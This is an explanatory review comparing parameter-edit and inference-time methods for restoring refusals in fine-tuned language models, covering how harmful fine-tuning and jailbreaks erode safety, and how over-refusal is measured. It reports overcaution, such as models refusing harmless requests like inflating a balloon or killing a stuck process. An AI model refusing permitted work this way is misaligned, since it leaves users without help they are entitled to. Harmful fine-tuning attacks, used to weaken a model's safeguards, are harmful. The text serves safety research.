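# Comparing safety-transfer methods for fine-tuned language models with parameter edits and inference-time alignment

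## What is compared and how it is measured

Developers first pre-train a general-purpose language model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to use language. They then train it for safety on example answers, or on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, until it refuses requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. Many organisations then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from one field, such as coding or medicine. The result, called a downstream model, often refuses harmful requests less reliably than the original.

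Several kinds of method aim to restore the safe behaviour a model can lose in fine-tuning. Safety transfer carries safe behaviour into the fine-tuned model from an aligned reference model (one that already refuses harmful requests) without a second round of safety training. It is usually done with a parameter edit, a change computed from existing model weights and applied to the fine-tuned ones. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights alone and changes the prompt, the model's internal activations or the choice of tokens (words and pieces of words) while the model generates text. Papers that propose such methods compare them with rivals, but the results are hard to compare across papers. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 recent defences against this loss of safety and found that over 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used.

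### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Each fine-tuning example consists of a system prompt s (standing instructions), a user message u and the answer a that the model should learn to give. Training starts from the weights θ and looks for the change Δθ that makes those answers as probable as possible:

minimise over Δθ: −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

If the examples contain no refusals, this sum does not measure whether the model still refuses, so training can shift the weights that produce refusals without worsening the objective.

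Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, takes less compute because it freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers while the 16.8 million in W stay fixed. Hossain and colleagues report that commercial fine-tuning services typically use LoRA or a similar method. The provider does the safety training once, a customer uploads a file of examples, and the service runs a light second pass of training on that file. Nobody repeats the safety training afterward, so the provider relies on the model's refusals surviving the second pass.

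Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with one pass over ordinary instruction datasets. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses with the worst grade. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, the rates were 12.1% and 23.9%. The system prompt was the same before and after fine-tuning, so it did not cause the increases.

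Deliberate attacks do far more damage. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate to 80% for Llama and about 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the harmless case is the one that matters for safety transfer, because it affects people who did nothing wrong. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless.

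The amount of safety a model loses during fine-tuning varies widely. In the Llama experiments, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to greater losses. The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers selected the harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients, and found that training on this selection degraded safety. In contrast, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, saw little change in harmfulness when they fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on SST2, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment.

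Papers disagree about how much fine-tuning on maths problems weakens a model's safety. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four model families with LoRA on up to five kinds of harmless data. Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 resulting models, by up to 64.5 percentage points, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell by only 2.8 points after training on maths problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses for the same model after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The two papers used different training recipes and different safety tests, and either difference could explain the gap. Anyone testing a repair therefore has to measure the damage in that particular model first, because a low unsafe rate after the repair is weak evidence that it worked if fine-tuning did little damage.

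### Who can use which method

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals back into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca run on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, though this was still well above the original 5.5%. Only someone who controls the training data can use this remedy, and each of the others has its own requirements.

Huang and colleagues sort defences by whether they act during the original safety training, during fine-tuning, or afterwards. Seth and colleagues add methods that act at generation time, and split repairs to a finished model into those that only do arithmetic on its weights and those that retrain it. Combining the two schemes gives five groups.

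| When the method acts | What it does | What its user must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Makes safety training harder to undo, for instance by training the model to refuse even when its activations are disturbed | Control of the safety training, harmful questions with safe answers, and for some methods harmful answers too |
| During fine-tuning | Mixes in safety examples, penalises drift from the aligned model, filters the data or changes the training prompt | The fine-tuning data and control of the training run |
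| After, by arithmetic | Adds, projects or blends weights | The fine-tuned weights, plus matching aligned and base models |
| After, by training | Trains the model to unlearn harmful content | The fine-tuned weights, a set of content to forget and a set to retain |
| At generation | Changes the prompt, the activations or the choice of tokens | Anything from control of the prompt to access to activations and token probabilities |

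Safety transfer belongs mostly in the third row. Its methods commonly use a safety vector, the difference in weights between a safer and a less safe version of the same model. *EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires an aligned model with the same architecture as the downstream model, and the pre-trained model from before fine-tuning, but none of the downstream model's training data. The method involves some training because it gets its safety vector by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful examples, but the same vector can then be used for many downstream models of that architecture.

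The methods people can use depend on their access to the model and its training data. At the time of Qi and colleagues' study, a customer fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service could choose the data and the number of passes over it, but had no access to the weights. They could add safety examples or reword the prompt, but could not edit parameters. Someone who downloads a medical model from a public repository can edit its parameters, but probably doesn't have the fine-tuning data, so they cannot rerun the fine-tuning with a safeguard in place. A company that fine-tuned an open model itself can do almost anything except redo the original developer's safety training.

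Seth and colleagues base their advice on the same constraints. They recommend that people who control the training start with a safeguard during fine-tuning, and that people who can't change the weights consider generation-time methods. For people who can edit the weights and have suitable reference models, they suggest trying a parameter edit first, because it takes seconds while retraining takes hours.

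Access also affects how to interpret a ranking of these methods. A safeguard applied during fine-tuning starts from the intact aligned model, while a parameter edit starts from a model whose alignment fine-tuning has already damaged. If the safeguard ranks higher, that result helps the company with the training data but not someone who downloaded the finished model. That person's alternatives to safety transfer are other parameter edits, generation-time methods and perhaps unlearning.

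### Unsafe rate, utility score and over-refusal

Three measurements do most of the work in these comparisons.

- Unsafe rate = unsafe responses ÷ all harmful test prompts
- Utility score = task questions answered correctly ÷ all task questions
- Over-refusal rate = harmless test prompts refused ÷ all harmless test prompts

The first two are the definitions that Wu and colleagues use. The unsafe rate goes by many names. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) calls it attack success rate and writes it as an average over the set H of harmful prompts:

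ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ 1[Judge(response of model θ to x) = unsafe], summed over every x in H

The term in square brackets counts 1 when the judge model, a second model that labels responses, marks the answer unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

Over-refusal is harder to define. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines it as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one exists. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for them. *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, attributes the problem to models being too sensitive to particular words. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, with a response that called the question "not meaningful". Researchers must also decide whether to count partial refusals as well as full ones, as *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) does.

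None of the three numbers is safe to read alone. Imagine four extreme models:

| Imaginary model | Unsafe rate | Utility score | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Complies with everything, competently | 1 | High | 0 |
| Produces only gibberish | 0, if the judge lets gibberish pass | 0 | 0, if only refusals count |
| Does its own task well, refuses everything else | 0 | High | 1 |

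The first and third models have a perfect unsafe rate but are useless, which the utility score reveals. In tests by Seth and colleagues, one method reduced accuracy on GSM8K to zero, which a safety score could not have revealed. The fourth model looks ideal if only unsafe rate and utility are reported, and its flaw shows up only on harmless prompts from outside the task. For example, a coding assistant could pass every programming test and still refuse to tell its user how to kill a stuck process.

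How researchers label responses can affect the results as much as which measurement they choose. Some papers use a judge model, while others count any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, as Hossain and colleagues do for one of their two safety measures. Gibberish contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching counts it as a successful attack. A judge model may label the same text safe, though it can also mistakenly label it unsafe. Severity thresholds differ too. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate counts only responses given the worst of five grades, so it excludes responses graded 4.

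In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a refusal classifier and the judge model Llama Guard disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts, or about 11%. In 92% of those disagreements, the response contained no explicit refusal but the judge rated it safe. Such a response could be evasive, off-topic or broken. The paper therefore keeps the two measures separate and adds a coherence check. It counts a response as a coherent refusal only if it matches a refusal pattern and the text is reasonably predictable under the original model.

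Some papers fold two of the numbers into one. *SLIM* (2026), which proposes a way of merging models, computes a balanced safety score from the refusal rate on harmful prompts, R_h, and on harmless ones, R_b, both in per cent:

balanced score = (R_h + 100 − R_b) ÷ 2

A model that refuses everything scores (100 + 100 − 100) ÷ 2 = 50, and so does one that refuses nothing. This makes the score much harder to game than an unsafe rate. But it gives equal weight to a wrongly refused question and a wrongly answered one, which few hospitals or banks would accept without argument. The score also depends on which harmless prompts are used. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* found over-refusal consistently worse on XSTest than on everyday requests from the Open Assistant dataset, so an over-refusal rate is of little use without the name of the test set.

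### How large a difference has to be

A test set is a sample of all the harmful prompts that people might write, and another sample would give a slightly different unsafe rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to express this for language models. If a share p of n independent prompts draws an unsafe response, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

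and a 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of p. Take an unsafe rate of 0.05. With 200 prompts the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or about 0.015, and the interval stretches from 0.02 to 0.08. With 2,000 prompts the standard error is about 0.005 and the interval is 0.04 to 0.06. Ten times the prompts buys only about three times the precision. On this yardstick the original finding is secure: Llama's rise from 0.3% to 16.1% on 330 prompts is a move from one response to 53. A paper that separates two repairs by a single percentage point on 200 prompts has separated them by two responses.

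The standard error formula is unreliable when the rate of unsafe responses is close to zero, as it is after a good repair. If none of 200 responses are unsafe, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. A rough statistical rule instead puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3/n, which is 0.015 here.

Groups of related prompts cause a different problem. CatQA, one of the test sets that Wu and colleagues use, has 550 harmful questions in 55 groups of ten on related themes. If a model treats all ten questions in a group alike, the test has about 55 independent observations rather than 550, and the standard error for a rate of 0.05 is about 0.029 rather than 0.009. The actual standard error lies between these two values. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. All of these figures cover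 only the random variation from sampling prompts, not mistakes by the judge, randomness in training or the choice of settings for each method.

Comparing two methods on the same prompts can recover some precision. Suppose method A gives 16 unsafe responses to 200 prompts and method B gives 8, for unsafe-response rates of 0.08 and 0.04. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 0.024. The 95% interval for the difference is then about −0.01 to 0.09, so B's lower rate could be due to chance.

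A paired calculation takes the difference between the two methods on each prompt (1, 0 or −1) and finds the standard error of the average difference. If B's 8 failures all fall among A's 16, so that B fixed eight prompts and broke none, the standard error is 0.014 and the interval becomes 0.01 to 0.07, which excludes zero. If the two methods had failed on entirely different prompts, pairing would not have narrowed the interval. Miller recommends pairing wherever it is practical, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. The calculation requires the label for every response, so a reader who has only the published rates cannot do it.

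The last trap is averaging. Wu and colleagues measure unsafe rates on four test sets of very different sizes. Their results for a coding model before any repair were:

| Test set | Prompts | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench (subset) | 2,000 | 0.626 |
| CatQA | 550 | 0.924 |
| DangerousQA | 200 | 0.885 |
| HarmfulQA | 1,960 | 0.771 |

The paper reports the plain average of the four rates, 0.802. Weighting each rate by its number of prompts gives a pooled rate of about 0.732 across all 4,710 prompts. The plain average is higher because the largest set has the lowest rate, and because each DangerousQA prompt gets ten times the weight of a SALAD-Bench prompt. The choice of average also affects comparisons between methods. On the same coding model, the parameter edit Safe LoRA averages 0.048 and one variant of EnchTable averages 0.046, practically a tie, but their pooled rates are 0.062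 and 0.052.

Both averages are valid. A plain average treats each test set as one kind of danger and weights them all equally, while a pooled rate weights every prompt equally, so larger sets count for more. The plain average is noisier because the smallest set influences it as much as the largest. If the true rate were 0.05 in every set, the plain average over these 4,710 prompts would be about as precise as a pooled rate over 2,000.

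Either average can also hide a disagreement between benchmarks that matters more than the average itself. Seth and colleagues, who use a plain average over seven benchmarks, found that one medically fine-tuned Llama model refused 79.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

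## Safe LoRA and RESTA, the two parameter edits used as safety baselines

Wu and colleagues compare EnchTable with existing methods, including Safe LoRA and RESTA, two parameter edits from 2024 that aim to restore safety. Both subtract the weights of a less safe version of a model from those of a safer one. Safe LoRA uses the difference to filter the changes made by fine-tuning, while RESTA adds it to the fine-tuned weights.

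### How Safe LoRA filters an update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, describe an edit that needs no data and no further training. It treats each layer that LoRA changed separately:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. For an open model such as Llama 2, these are normally the published chat model and the published base model.
2. Build a projection matrix from V: Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying an update by Ĉ keeps the part that lies in the directions V spans and deletes the rest.
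3. Compute the cosine similarity between the LoRA update ΔW and its projection ĈΔW. A value of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone, to keep what the model learned about its task.

For example, a layer might have only two weights, (1.0, 1.0) in the aligned model and (1.0, 0.5) in the unaligned model, so V = (0, 0.5). Fine-tuning changes the aligned weights by (0.8, −0.2). The projection sets the first number to zero and leaves (0, −0.2), which has a similarity of 0.24 to the full update. This is below the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues use in one experiment, so Safe LoRA would replace the update with its projection, and the weights would become (1.0, 0.8).

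In this example, Safe LoRA discards the change to the first weight and keeps the step back toward the unaligned model. This follows from its hypothesis that fine-tuning does damage when it departs from the directions in V. The projection ignores which way along V an update points, so an update of (0, −0.5), which would exactly reverse the alignment, has a similarity of 1 and is left unchanged. The same algebra holds for full-sized matrices, although a real update is unlikely to be an exact reversal.

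For their main results, Hsu and colleagues use a faster approximation, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It takes 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17, and it scored slightly better in their tests. C also changes the size of the update, so it is not a true projection. In the example, it leaves (0, −0.1) instead of (0, −0.2). In a real layer, it multiplies the update by a different factor in each of V's principal directions, and the factors sum to ‖V‖. If the layer has 4,096 directions, the average factor is ‖V‖/4,096, so most of the update shrinks to nearly zero unless ‖V‖ is very large.

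The exact version can fail in the opposite way, by doing nothing. This happens if V is square and its directions span the whole space, because Ĉ is then the identity matrix. In Hsu and colleagues' test, the exact version did restore refusals, which suggests that V's directions did not span the whole space, at least to the precision of the computation.

### How RESTA adds safety back

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, have a different account of the damage. They treat the fine-tuning update as a useful change plus a step backwards along a safety vector δ_safe:

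update = δ_task − λδ_safe

RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic) adds some of the vector back:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γδ_safe

If γ equals λ, the two safety terms cancel. The true λ is unknown, so the authors set γ to 0.5 for every model.

RESTA obtains its safety vector by fine-tuning the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracting the resulting unsafe model from the aligned one. Safe LoRA subtracts the base model from the chat model, but that difference also contains the training that taught the model to follow instructions.

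In the two-weight example, the step of −0.2 corresponds to a λ of 0.4. RESTA adds half of (0, 0.5) to the fine-tuned weights, moving them from (1.8, 0.8) to (1.8, 1.05). The first weight keeps its fine-tuned value, and the second ends slightly past its aligned value.

A variant of RESTA first applies DARE (Drop and REscale) to the fine-tuning update. DARE sets each number in the update to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the update the same on average. RESTA uses p = 0.3. In the example, there is a 49% chance that DARE keeps both numbers and rescales them to (1.14, −0.29), and a 21% chance that it removes only the harmful −0.2. The RESTA paper argues that fewer non-zero changes let the safety vector have more effect.

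| Two-weight example | Weights |
|---|---|
| Aligned model | (1.0, 1.0) |
| After fine-tuning | (1.8, 0.8) |
| Safe LoRA, exact projection | (1.0, 0.8) |
| Safe LoRA, fast version | (1.0, 0.9) |
| RESTA | (1.8, 1.05) |
| RESTA with DARE, if both numbers survive | (2.14, 0.96) |

The example favors RESTA because the damage is in the second weight, which RESTA corrects. If refusals instead depended on the first weight staying near 1.0, Safe LoRA would restore them and RESTA would not.

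### The original Safe LoRA experiments

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Gemma model with LoRA, changing two attention matrices in each layer. They trained on 100 harmful examples alone (PureBad), on 1,000 dialogue summaries with or without those 100 examples, and on the harmless Alpaca dataset. They measured safety with Qi and colleagues' test and GPT-4 grading, and also counted responses that contained no refusal phrase.

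| Model and fine-tuning data | No refusal phrase, before → after Safe LoRA | Task score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, PureBad | 95.8% → 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 (MT-Bench) |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 86.7% → 6.7% | 5.06 → 5.62 (MT-Bench) |
| Llama 2, summaries + harmful | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% (ROUGE-1) |
| Llama 2, summaries only | 9.7% → 3.9% | 49.6% → 51.0% (ROUGE-1) |
| Llama 3, summaries + harmful | 20.6% → 10.3% | 49.4% → 49.0% (ROUGE-1) |
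| Llama 3, summaries only | 7.3% → 7.0% | 49.0% → 47.6% (ROUGE-1) |
| Gemma, summaries + harmful | 93.3% → 32.4% | 50.0% → 46.5% (ROUGE-1) |

MT-Bench is a test of general conversation that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

The PureBad result looks the most impressive but is the least informative. Hsu and colleagues projected every LoRA layer in that run, and the repaired model scored almost exactly like the original chat model, which had 3.0% on the refusal measure and 6.31 on MT-Bench. Undoing the fine-tuning would produce nearly the same scores. That is the right outcome for PureBad, since the model learns nothing worth keeping from it, but for the same reason the run can't show whether Safe LoRA restores safety while keeping useful skills learned in fine-tuning.

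The summaries are a better test. On Llama 2, Safe LoRA projected only 7 of the 64 matrices that LoRA had changed, and the model kept nearly all of the skill it had gained from fine-tuning (the original chat model scored 34%). Gemma lost more of that skill after Safe LoRA was applied, and about a third of its responses to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase.

The evidence that Safe LoRA outperforms the rival defences in the paper is weaker. One of them, SafeInstr, mixes safety examples into the training data. If the percentages refer to Qi and colleagues' 330 prompts, 29 responses lacked a refusal phrase with Safe LoRA on the mixed summaries with Llama 2, compared with 34 for SafeInstr. On Llama 3, SafeInstr did better, with 28 such responses to Safe LoRA's 34. Safe LoRA did much better on Alpaca, but there SafeInstr had about ten safety examples among some 50,000 training records.

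Hsu and colleagues also set a different number of projected layers for each proportion of harmful data, using 7 layers when harmful examples were 10% of the data, 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't know how much harmful data went into it, so they would have to find the right number of layers by testing.

### The original RESTA experiments

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested one aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned it on each of five datasets (Alpaca in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus code and maths), once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, which produced ten models. They used GPT-4 to judge the responses and excluded any that its content filter kept it from labelling. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent, averaged over the five datasets.

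| Test set (prompts) | Original | LoRA | LoRA + RESTA | LoRA + RESTA with DARE | Full | Full + RESTA | Full + RESTA with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA (550) | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| HarmfulQA (196) | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| AdversarialQA (200) | 1.5 | 29.7 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| DangerousQA (200) | 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

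The CatQA row is weaker evidence because the 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from CatQA and make up almost a fifth of that test. The paper's headline figures exclude CatQA, but they use the better variant in each case. They show a fall from 18.6% to 5.1% with LoRA, where the better variant uses DARE, and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning, where it doesn't.

RESTA reduced task performance only slightly. Accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems stayed at 26.4% with LoRA, and the coding score fell from 15.9% to 14.6%, a difference of two problems out of 164. But RESTA often restored only part of the lost safety. The LoRA coding model still gave unsafe responses to 21% of CatQA questions, down from 46%. On a Chinese translation of CatQA, the average unsafe response rate for two LoRA models fell from 55% to 38%, compared with 15% for the original model.

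The paper also varied the strength γ for one model fine-tuned on Chinese data. The model's task performance stayed steady until γ reached about 1, and by then the model was as safe as the original Llama 2. A strength of 0.5 was therefore cautious for that model, but it may not suit others.

### What each edit assumes

Safe LoRA assumes that fine-tuning started from an aligned model. It can remove or shrink parts of the update, but it relies on the starting weights for safe behaviour. Suppose someone fine-tuned the unaligned model in the two-weight example, moving it from (1.0, 0.5) to (1.8, 0.5). Projecting that update leaves (0, 0), so the model returns to (1.0, 0.5) and has neither the safety nor the skill. RESTA can still help, but it needs a γ of 1 instead of 0.5 to bring the second weight up to 1.0. This matters for models from public repositories, because their makers may have started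 from an aligned or an unaligned model. Wu and colleagues explicitly include both cases in their problem setting.

Both methods also need matching checkpoints, meaning saved versions of the same model. If two models have different architectures, the subtraction is impossible. If they share an architecture but were pre-trained separately, the subtraction is possible but means very little, because weights in the same position may not do the same job in both networks. A missing base model is a smaller problem. Hsu and colleagues made an unaligned model by fine-tuning the chat model on a few harmful examples, and Safe LoRA worked about as well with it as with Meta's base model.

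It also matters whether a model was fine-tuned with LoRA or in full. Hsu and colleagues designed Safe LoRA for LoRA and extended it to full fine-tuning by projecting the whole difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. They tested this extension on PureBad, where deleting the entire update would have counted as a success. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on useful tasks with both kinds of fine-tuning, but made a separate safety vector for each kind.

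The results in the Safe LoRA and RESTA papers don't necessarily hold for newer models. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) retested Safe LoRA in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* and found that it generally made Llama models safer but somewhat less accurate. Results for Qwen models were mixed.

### General merging methods as baselines

Wu and colleagues also compare against four methods that were not designed for safety. Model merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one model so that a single set of weights has all their skills.

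- TIES deletes the smallest changes in each model's update. Where the remaining changes to a weight disagree in sign, it keeps the sign with the larger total and averages only the changes that share it.
- Model Breadcrumbs deletes both the smallest changes and the extreme ones in each layer, then adds up what is left.
- Model Stock averages the fine-tuned models and then moves the average back toward the model they started from. The wider the angle between their updates, the further back it goes.
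- TSVM (Task Singular Vectors Merge) keeps the main directions of each update, adjusts them so that they overlap less, and adds them together.

Using one of these methods for safety means treating safety as one more skill to merge, and the methods' assumptions may not hold in that case. When TIES merges only two updates and they move a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the larger change. If fine-tuning moved the weight by −0.2 and the safety update moves it by +0.1, TIES discards the safety change.

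Model Stock is designed for updates that point in broadly similar directions. When it merges two models, their average makes up 2cos θ/(1 + cos θ) of the merged weights, where θ is the angle between the updates, and the starting model makes up the rest. If a coding update and a safety update are nearly at right angles, with cos θ = 0.1, the average contributes 18% and the starting model 82%, so most of both updates is lost. TSVM is also poorly suited to a safety repair, which has only two tasks. According to Wu and colleagues, its adjustment introduces a large approximation error that can be reduced only when there are many tasks.

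These baselines are still useful for testing whether a specialised safety method does better than ready-made merging of the same models. If TIES did just as well, the specialised method's added complexity would be hard to justify. But a poor score for TIES doesn't show that merging in general can't restore safety, because this particular rule may fail with two updates, or its settings may have needed adjusting. The result also depends on whether the coding model is merged with a full chat model or with a safety vector.

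### Whether safety has its own part of the weights

Safe LoRA's projection relies on the assumption, stated by Hsu and colleagues, that weight space has a region associated with safety and that subtracting an unaligned model from an aligned one finds it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters.

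Aligned models were fine-tuned on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples. Each update was then projected onto the main directions of the alignment difference and, as a control, onto random directions. The alignment directions kept the same share of the harmful updates as of the maths updates, and no more than random directions did, which suggests that they are not specific to safety.

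The part of each update along the alignment directions had slightly more effect than a random part of equal size, making the maths model better at maths and the harmful model more harmful. For one small Llama model, with three-quarters of the directions kept, the harmfulness grade was 3.66 along the alignment directions and 3.56 along random ones, on a scale of 1 to 5. The gap is small, but Safe LoRA's hypothesis predicts a lower grade along the alignment directions, since it treats that part of the update as the safe part to keep.

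Ponkshe and colleagues then tried the reverse, training models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples and deleting the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together, and accuracy fell faster than when they deleted random directions. The main directions of the harmful update also overlapped more with those of the maths update than with those of the alignment difference. Individual layers showed no cleaner separation, which weakens the argument that Safe LoRA succeeds by choosing the right layers.

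They conclude that projecting an update controls how much a model's behaviour changes, without distinguishing good changes from bad. Safe LoRA's results are compatible with this, because its fast version shrinks updates and fine-tuning often damages safety more than it improves a skill. A control that shrinks updates by the same amount in the layers Safe LoRA selects, but without using V, could show whether shrinkage alone restores safety equally well. Hsu and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with other defences instead of running this control.

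This criticism applies less to RESTA, which can work even if harmful changes don't occupy a separate region. It only needs a vector that, at the chosen strength, increases refusals a lot and reduces task performance a little. Still, if safety and general ability share directions, adding the vector at a higher strength should eventually damage both.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, take the other side of the dispute and combine the two older ideas. LSSF adds a safety vector, as RESTA does, but projects the vector first to remove the parts that would harm other abilities. It gets the projection from the aligned model's activity instead of from a difference in weights:

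1. Fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful examples and subtract the result from the aligned model, which gives the safety vector.
2. Run 128 harmful questions with safe refusals through the aligned model and record the output of each weight matrix.
3. Find the main directions of those outputs, and keep enough of them to pass a set share of their total entropy, a measure of how widely the information is spread. The number kept varies from one matrix to another.
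4. Project the safety vector onto those directions and add it to the fine-tuned weights.

The evidence for a separable safety region comes from adding such a vector to a model that had not been fine-tuned for a task. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. This training raised its safety score on AdvBench's harmful prompts from 0.87 to 0.98 but lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.3 to 20.0. When they instead added only the projected part of that change to the original model, the AdvBench score again reached 0.98 and the reasoning score was 68.5.

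This is good evidence that some changes increase refusals with little loss of other skills. It doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that harmful updates are spread through directions that useful updates also use. The paper's mathematical proof doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that the component which harms general ability has no effect on safety and so stays out of the main directions, which is close to its conclusion.

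LSSF also did well at repairing a fine-tuned model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic, with harmful examples mixed into the training data.

| Llama 3.1, Yahoo Answers | Accuracy | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, HarmfulQA | Refusals, CatQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| RESTA | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
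| LSSF | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

RESTA performs far worse here than in its original paper, but Zhou and colleagues ran it at a strength of 1, twice the strength Bhardwaj and colleagues used. Too high a strength could explain the lost accuracy, though it is a less obvious explanation for the weak AdvBench result. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same strength lowered accuracy by only five points and brought AdvBench refusals to 0.94. Testing RESTA at several strengths would show how much of LSSF's lead comes from its projection and how much from the strength chosen for RESTA.

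## SafeDecoding, Self-Reminder and HyperSafe, three methods that act at inference time

Wu and colleagues' two remaining baselines, SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder, act while a model generates text and leave its weights unchanged. Both are defenses against jailbreaks of general chat models, and neither paper tested a model fine-tuned for a task such as coding or medicine. HyperSafe, a 2026 method, is designed for fine-tuned models.

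### How SafeDecoding chooses the first tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token a probability, and a decoding rule picks one. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *SafeDecoding* that when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first token, tokens that would begin a refusal, such as "I" or "Sorry", still rank near the top. SafeDecoding raises the probability of those tokens using an expert, a copy of the model with extra training in refusing.

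To make the expert, Xu and colleagues ask the original model 36 harmful questions, twice each, keep the answers that GPT-4 classes as refusals, and fine-tune the model on them with LoRA. This takes under a minute. They use the model's own refusals because training on a public dataset would change the expert's most likely opening words, so its top tokens would no longer match the original model's.

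For each of the first two tokens of a reply, SafeDecoding then does the following:

1. Both models read the prompt and rank the possible next tokens.
2. The method takes the top k tokens from each list, with k just large enough for the lists to share five. Only shared tokens are eligible.
3. It scores each eligible token x from its probability under the two models:

P(x) = p_original(x) + α(p_expert(x) − p_original(x))

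4. It rescales the scores to sum to 1 and picks a token.

From the third token on, the original model continues alone. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which makes the score 3p_expert − 2p_original, and always pick the highest-scoring token. Here is how that works with invented probabilities for two requests, one for a phishing email and one for help with killing a stuck computer process:

| Request | Token | Original | Expert | Score |
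|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.04 | −1.28 |
| Phishing email | "I", as in "I cannot" | 0.08 | 0.70 | 1.94 |
| Stuck process | "To", as in "To kill it, type" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Stuck process | "I", as in "I cannot" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

The first result is the intended one. In the second case, SafeDecoding refuses even though both models give answering a higher probability than refusing. An α of 1 would reproduce the expert's probabilities, and a larger α exaggerates the expert's differences from the original model. At an α of 3, SafeDecoding refuses whenever the expert's lead for answering is less than two-thirds of the original model's lead. Here the lead falls from 0.55 in the original model to 0.05 in the expert, so a modest increase in caution is enough to produce a refusal.

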